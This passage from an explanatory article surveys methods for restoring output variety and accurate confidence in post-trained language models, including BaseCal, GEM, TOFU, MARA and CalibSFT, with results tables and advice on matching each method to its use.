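The written probabilities are text and need not match how often people would give each answer. Lists can also be too even. For example, West and Potts's post-trained models avoided repeats when listing random numbers. Generating five full-length stories also takes about five times as much computation as generating one, even if the user reads only one.

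Another option is to choose a model for each request. Liu and colleagues tested 18 open models with up to 72 billion parameters, collecting 50 answers per request from each. They measured diversity coverage, which is the total quality of the distinct answers divided by the highest total that 50 answers could reach. On ordinary chat requests, the best single model scored 23.8%. Always choosing the best model for each request would have scored 33.0%, but that requires running all 18 first. A small classifier that predicted the best model from the request alone reached 26.3%, about a quarter of the possible gain.

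The best single model on those requests was one of the smallest, a version of Olmo 2 with one billion parameters. It gave nearly 43 distinct answers out of 50, but their average quality was 3.0, compared with 4.5 when the best model for each request answered it. Because the score adds up quality over distinct answers, a model can score well by giving many mediocre answers, so a user who wants three good suggestions might prefer a different model.

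Other methods supply the randomness from outside. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes String Seed of Thought, a prompting method that uses random strings as the source of variety. The paper's own method, MoDA, uses reinforcement learning to train the model with explicit tokens that stand for different modes, so changing the token changes the kind of answer.

### Correcting confidence after training

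If a model gives one answer per question and users are happy with that, only its confidence needs correcting. Kadavath and colleagues corrected it with a single temperature, fitted on questions with known answers, but the right temperature differs between sets of questions.

In 2025, Luo and colleagues developed DACA, a calibration method that doesn't need known answers. It fits the temperature so that the post-trained model's probabilities match the base model's, using only multiple-choice questions on which both models choose the same option. It leaves out questions on which they disagree because the post-trained model may have learned the right answer since pretraining, and matching the base model's low confidence in that answer would then make the post-trained model underconfident.

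Tan and colleagues' method, BaseCal, also works on free-form answers. In its simpler version, the post-trained model writes a reply, and the base model assigns a probability to each token of that reply, given the same question. The average of these probabilities is the confidence score. If the base model assigns 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8 to the tokens of a three-token reply, the confidence is 0.7, whatever probabilities the post-trained model assigned to them.

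The cheaper version avoids running a second model on every reply. Tan and colleagues record the final internal state of both models at each token of the same replies, then fit a linear map from one to the other:

estimated base state = W × post-trained state + b

The matrix W and the vector b are fitted by least squares. The base model's output layer turns the estimated state into token probabilities. The chatbot still generates its replies from its original states, so the quality of the replies doesn't change.

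These are average calibration errors for instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Olmo 2 7B:

| Source of the confidence score | Needs known answers | Five question sets | MMLU only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-trained model's token probabilities | no | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Temperature fitted to known answers | yes | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| DACA | no | – | 0.06 |
| BaseCal, running the base model | no | 0.16 | 0.04 |
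| BaseCal, linear map | no | 0.19 | 0.06 |

Fitting a temperature is usually best when the answers to similar questions are known. Without those answers, BaseCal more than halves the calibration error when it runs the base model, and the linear map works about as well on question sets it wasn't fitted to. Larger base models are also better references. In the Qwen2.5 family, the calibration error on trivia after running the base model fell from 0.11 at 7 billion parameters to 0.04 at 72 billion.

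BaseCal's scores may separate right answers from wrong ones less well than the table suggests. Tan and colleagues kept only answers above a confidence threshold and found higher accuracy with BaseCal at every threshold. But BaseCal lowers confidence overall, so fewer answers pass, and keeping fewer answers usually raises accuracy. A fairer test would keep the same number of answers under both methods.

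BaseCal also requires the base model's output layer, which companies with proprietary models rarely release. Tan and colleagues tested it on short factual answers, not on long replies or difficult reasoning. It can't restore variety, because it gives each reply a more accurate confidence score without changing which replies the model gives.

### Broader data or a different loss

Changing the SFT stage requires retraining, but it can change the replies themselves. The most direct way is to use examples from more sources, as in Skobelev and colleagues' survey experiments and Olmo 3's second round of SFT. Good examples written by many people are expensive, though, and examples from several chatbots may share the same habits.

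Some researchers have changed the loss instead. *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) starts with an example of ordinary SFT in which four tokens have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If the example answer uses the third token, one training step changes the tokens' raw scores in proportion to −0.4, −0.3, +0.8 and −0.1. The step lowers the scores of all the other tokens, including reasonable ones, such as "tea" when the example is "I like coffee". On a small dataset, repeated steps can give the example token nearly all the probability.

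Their alternative, GEM (game-theoretic entropy maximization), sharpens the model's current probabilities with a temperature below 1 and uses the sharpened values to set how much each token loses. At 0.7, the value in their main experiments, the changes become about −0.46, −0.31, +0.83 and −0.06. The strongest rival loses more, and the rare token keeps more of its probability. They call this temperature β, but it is unrelated to the weight on a KL penalty.

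When Llama 3.1 8B was fine-tuned on a dataset of chatbot answers, the entropy of its output distribution was 0.76 with GEM, compared with 0.42 with ordinary SFT. GEM also raised the share of HumanEval programming problems solved at least once in 100 attempts from 75.5% to 82.5%. The extra variety seems to have done almost no harm to this model's performance. Success on a single direct attempt stayed at about 33%, and average scores on six general benchmarks fell 0.3 points below the pretrained model's, compared with 1.5 points under SFT.

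But GEM's optimum is flatter than the mix of answers in the data. It raises the data's frequencies to the power 0.7 and rescales them, so a 50/30/20 split between apple, pear and plum becomes about 45/31/24. This may be a useful correction when each prompt has one example answer, but it is a distortion when the data already represent a population.

Klypa and Cherednichenko prove that GEM has the same gradient as cross-entropy applied to the sharpened probabilities. With perfect training, it would therefore give the same next-token probabilities as ordinary SFT sampled at a temperature of 1/0.7, about 1.43. They point out that real fine-tuning stops short of this optimum, so the two methods can produce different weights. Tests of GEM should still include an ordinary SFT model sampled at the higher temperature, since changing the temperature requires no extra training.

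Their own loss, TOFU, adds a second change to GEM. It gives less weight to tokens the model already predicts well and more to those it underestimates, so rare patterns in the examples have more influence. They compared several losses by fine-tuning models on Alpaca, a set of instructions with answers written by an OpenAI model. These are the results for Olmo 2 13B on short stories. Overlap is measured by self-BLEU, so a lower score means the stories are more varied. A judge model scored quality from 0 to 5.

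| Model | Overlap between stories | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 12.3 | 3.7 |
| Ordinary SFT | 24.5 | 4.8 |
| GEM | 13.2 | 4.6 |
| TOFU | 11.9 | 4.6 |
| λ-PR, another loss designed for diversity | 3.9 | 3.0 |

GEM and TOFU keep most of the quality gain with about half the overlap. λ-PR produces the most varied stories, but they are worse than the untuned model's, so a diversity score is of little use without a quality score.

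The drop in average success per attempt can be much larger in mathematics. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's coverage of GSM8K, the share of problems it solved at least once in repeated attempts, was 81.7% after ordinary SFT and 88.0% after TOFU, but its average success per attempt dropped from 60.1% to 46.8%. Klypa and Cherednichenko describe the average success rates as stagnant or slightly lower, which doesn't fit this result. On MinervaMath, a harder set, TOFU raised the same model's coverage by nearly 8 points and lowered its average success by less than half a point. GEM had lower coverage than ordinary SFT on GSM8K for all three mathematics models, so its advantage in programming doesn't carry over to every task.

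Klypa and Cherednichenko conclude that standard SFT inherently reduces diversity. But language models wrote the answers in their instruction datasets, so they can't separate the effect of the training loss from that of teacher models whose answers lack variety. They also leave open whether the added variety survives later reinforcement learning. *PRISM* (2026) reports some progress on this question with a model whose variety users can control at sampling time. It finds that reinforcement learning on mathematics and code from this starting point avoids the collapse seen after standard SFT.

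Spectrum Tuning, which Sorensen and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps the usual loss but changes the training examples. They collected more than 90 tasks from over 40 data sources, covering people's differing preferences, numerical distributions and other cases with many valid answers. The model learns to infer the distribution of answers from its prompt and to predict further answers from that distribution. For example, a prompt showing one person's past choices calls for a different distribution than a prompt showing someone else's.

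Spectrum Tuning addresses a problem that ordinary SFT on one population leaves in place. A model tuned to reproduce the 50/30/20 fruit split may keep giving it even when the prompt describes people who hate apples. Sorensen and colleagues found that Spectrum Tuning often improved on both pretrained and instruction-tuned models in steerability, coverage of valid answers and fit to the requested distribution, including on datasets held out from training. Applying RLHF afterwards could narrow the model's outputs again.

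### Choosing different preference pairs

Preference training usually pairs the highest-reward reply with the lowest-reward one. In Diverse Preference Optimization, Lanchantin and colleagues also consider how common each reply is. They sample many replies to a prompt, score them with a reward model and set a margin. If the rewards run from 0 to 10 and the margin is 20%, replies that score at least 8 count as good and those that score 2 or less count as bad. They then train the model to prefer the rarest good reply over the most common bad one.

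Rarity can be measured by low probability under the model, uncommon words or another model's judgement. The method's extra computation is mainly for sampling and scoring the pool. In the persona task, the most varied version produced about 30% more variety than its starting model. On prompts asking for five story keywords, diversity rose by up to 74.6%, and the outputs won about as many quality comparisons as those of the baselines.

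When training rewards rare outputs, the measure of rarity determines which features become more varied. For example, a model trained to use uncommon names may give every character a new name but keep the same plot.

DPO has no term that stops training once the common and rare replies are equally likely, so it can make the rare replies too likely. Sampling a new pool at each step reduces this risk, because a reply that becomes common stops being preferred. This may be one reason the version that sampled during training produced up to 9% more variety than the version with fixed pairs.

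### Raising the reward for rare correct replies

RLVR gives every correct answer the same reward, so the optimal model keeps the reference model's proportions between them. GX-Chen and colleagues change the reward to make the optimum even. Their method, mode anchored reward augmentation or MARA, picks the reply z that is most likely under the reference model among those with rewards of at least τ. It leaves rewards below τ alone, and for every other reply uses

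new R(y) = R(z) + β × log [π_ref(z) / π_ref(y)]

Suppose a problem has two correct solutions. The reference model writes one 30% of the time and the other 2% of the time, and is wrong the remaining 68% of the time. With β = 0.1, the common solution keeps its reward of 1, and the rare one gets 1 + 0.1 × log 15, or about 1.27.

| Solution | Reference model | Optimum, ordinary reward | Optimum, MARA |
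|---|---|---|---|
| Common and correct | 30% | 94% | 50% |
| Rare and correct | 2% | 6% | 50% |
| Wrong | 68% | 0.01% | 0.005% |

The bonus works because the optimum multiplies each reference probability by exp(R/β). For any β above zero, dividing the bonus by β and taking the exponential gives a factor of 15, which exactly cancels the rare solution's disadvantage. Without a KL penalty, the bonus is zero and has no effect.

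In the experiment that rewarded 1 and 2 equally, many MARA runs ended close to an even split. The gains were smaller on open-ended chat, where GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B against one reward model, tested it on creative questions, and scored quality with a different reward model.

| Model | Quality | Distinct kinds of reply | Variety of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 4.0 | 0.220 |
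| RLOO, ordinary reinforcement learning | 1.28 | 3.9 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 4.1 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 4.6 | 0.193 |

MARA improved quality and slightly raised the number of distinct kinds, but no trained model matched the starting model's variety of meaning. A forward KL penalty gave the best results here. In the random-number task, MARA gave more variety than ordinary training with either penalty.

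MARA's target gives each acceptable reply the same probability, so it can still favor one kind of reply over another. If 30 acceptable replies recommend a dog and 10 recommend a cat, the optimum recommends a dog 75% of the time. The method also ignores differences in reward above the threshold τ, so if τ is low, it treats adequate and excellent replies alike. If the reward model wrongly accepts a strange reply, MARA gives that reply an especially large bonus because the reference model would rarely have written it.

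Developers can monitor reinforcement learning for collapse by sampling answers to the same prompts at each checkpoint and counting the different kinds of correct answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests tracking entropy, the share of distinct n-grams and the spread of rewards, and treats a fall in all three together as collapse. These measures are less reliable because rewards also become less spread out when a model learns to answer everything correctly, and the share of distinct n-grams can rise while meanings converge.

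### Rewarding accurate confidence

A reward for correctness alone gives a model no reason to express doubt. RLCR, a method that Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, build on, asks the model to state a confidence c between 0 and 1 after its answer. The reward is

R = z − (c − z)²

where z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 100% earns 0.40 on average, and stating 70% earns 0.49, which is the highest possible. With honest confidence, the average reward for an answer with probability p of being right is p². The model therefore still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

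In practice, models rarely state low confidence. Wang and colleagues found that three reasoning models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of replies, even though many of their answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning can only reward the confidence values the model samples, and the update for each value shrinks with its probability, so the model learns very slowly that "30%" would have scored better.

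Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of SFT before the reinforcement learning. They sample 50 answers to each question and set the target confidence for each answer halfway between the success rate on that question and the answer's own score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 30 of the 50 are right, the targets are 0.8 for right answers and 0.3 for wrong ones, which average to the true rate of 0.6. They balance the data so that every target value appears equally often. The model trains on the confidence in every answer, but on the reasoning only in correct ones.

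They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and also tested it on other kinds of questions.

| Training | Accuracy, mathematics | Calibration error, mathematics | Accuracy, other questions | Calibration error, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 0.34 | 45% | 0.47 |
| Reward for correctness only | 64% | 0.32 | 44% | 0.52 |
| RLCR | 65% | 0.14 | 44% | 0.31 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67% | 0.09 | 46% | 0.18 |

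Adding CalibSFT also lowered the error for all four of the other confidence-based methods tested. The gains are large and accuracy doesn't fall, but an error of 0.18 is still too high for users to rely on the confidence the model states. The method also depends on a reliable check of each answer, so it doesn't extend easily to advice or essays. The reward applies to the stated number, so it doesn't directly train the model to vary its answers when it is unsure.

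### Matching the remedy to the use

| Use | Without retraining | With retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Factual assistant | BaseCal, or a temperature fitted on similar questions | CalibSFT and a reward for accurate confidence |
| Creative tool | One request for many ideas, or several models | SFT on varied authors, then Diverse Preference Optimization |
| Simulated survey | Ask for percentages and draw from them with software | SFT on real answers, or Spectrum Tuning |
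| System that samples many solutions | A modest rise in temperature | GEM or TOFU for SFT, MARA for reinforcement learning |

A factual assistant doesn't need variety in its answers, so its developer can let it settle on the best one and focus on making its stated confidence accurate. The most important test is calibration on questions from a new source, where temperatures fitted on other questions tend to fail.

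Developers of a creative tool should ask people about originality separately, since overall preferences barely reflected it in West and Potts's poetry contests. A writer who wants ten ideas can ask the model for ten, but retraining makes more sense when each user sees only one reply and thousands of users would otherwise receive the same one.

A simulated survey needs the right proportions of answers, which rules out several of the methods above. If 95% of a group agrees with a statement, MARA would push the model toward an even split between two acceptable answers, and Diverse Preference Optimization would push it toward the minority view because that view is rare. Even GEM would lower the optimal share to about 89%. Developers who want a particular mix of viewpoints in ordinary replies can set it directly with the extra term that Dierking and colleagues proposed.

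A system that samples many solutions can tolerate less accurate attempts if a reliable check, such as a test suite, picks out a correct one. If each attempt independently has a 47% chance of success, at least one of four attempts succeeds 92% of the time. Without such a check, the system can't reliably tell which attempt is correct, so a model that is right 60% of the time on its first attempt is better.

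It is best not to reverse narrowing when it removed wrong, incoherent or harmful replies, or when users want one dependable result, such as the answer to a sum or output in a fixed data format. Klypa and Cherednichenko found that TOFU didn't make models with existing safeguards more likely to comply with malicious requests, but developers who raise variety should repeat that test on their own models. It is safer to apply diversity training only to prompts with several acceptable answers, and to compare the model's replies to all other prompts before and after the training.
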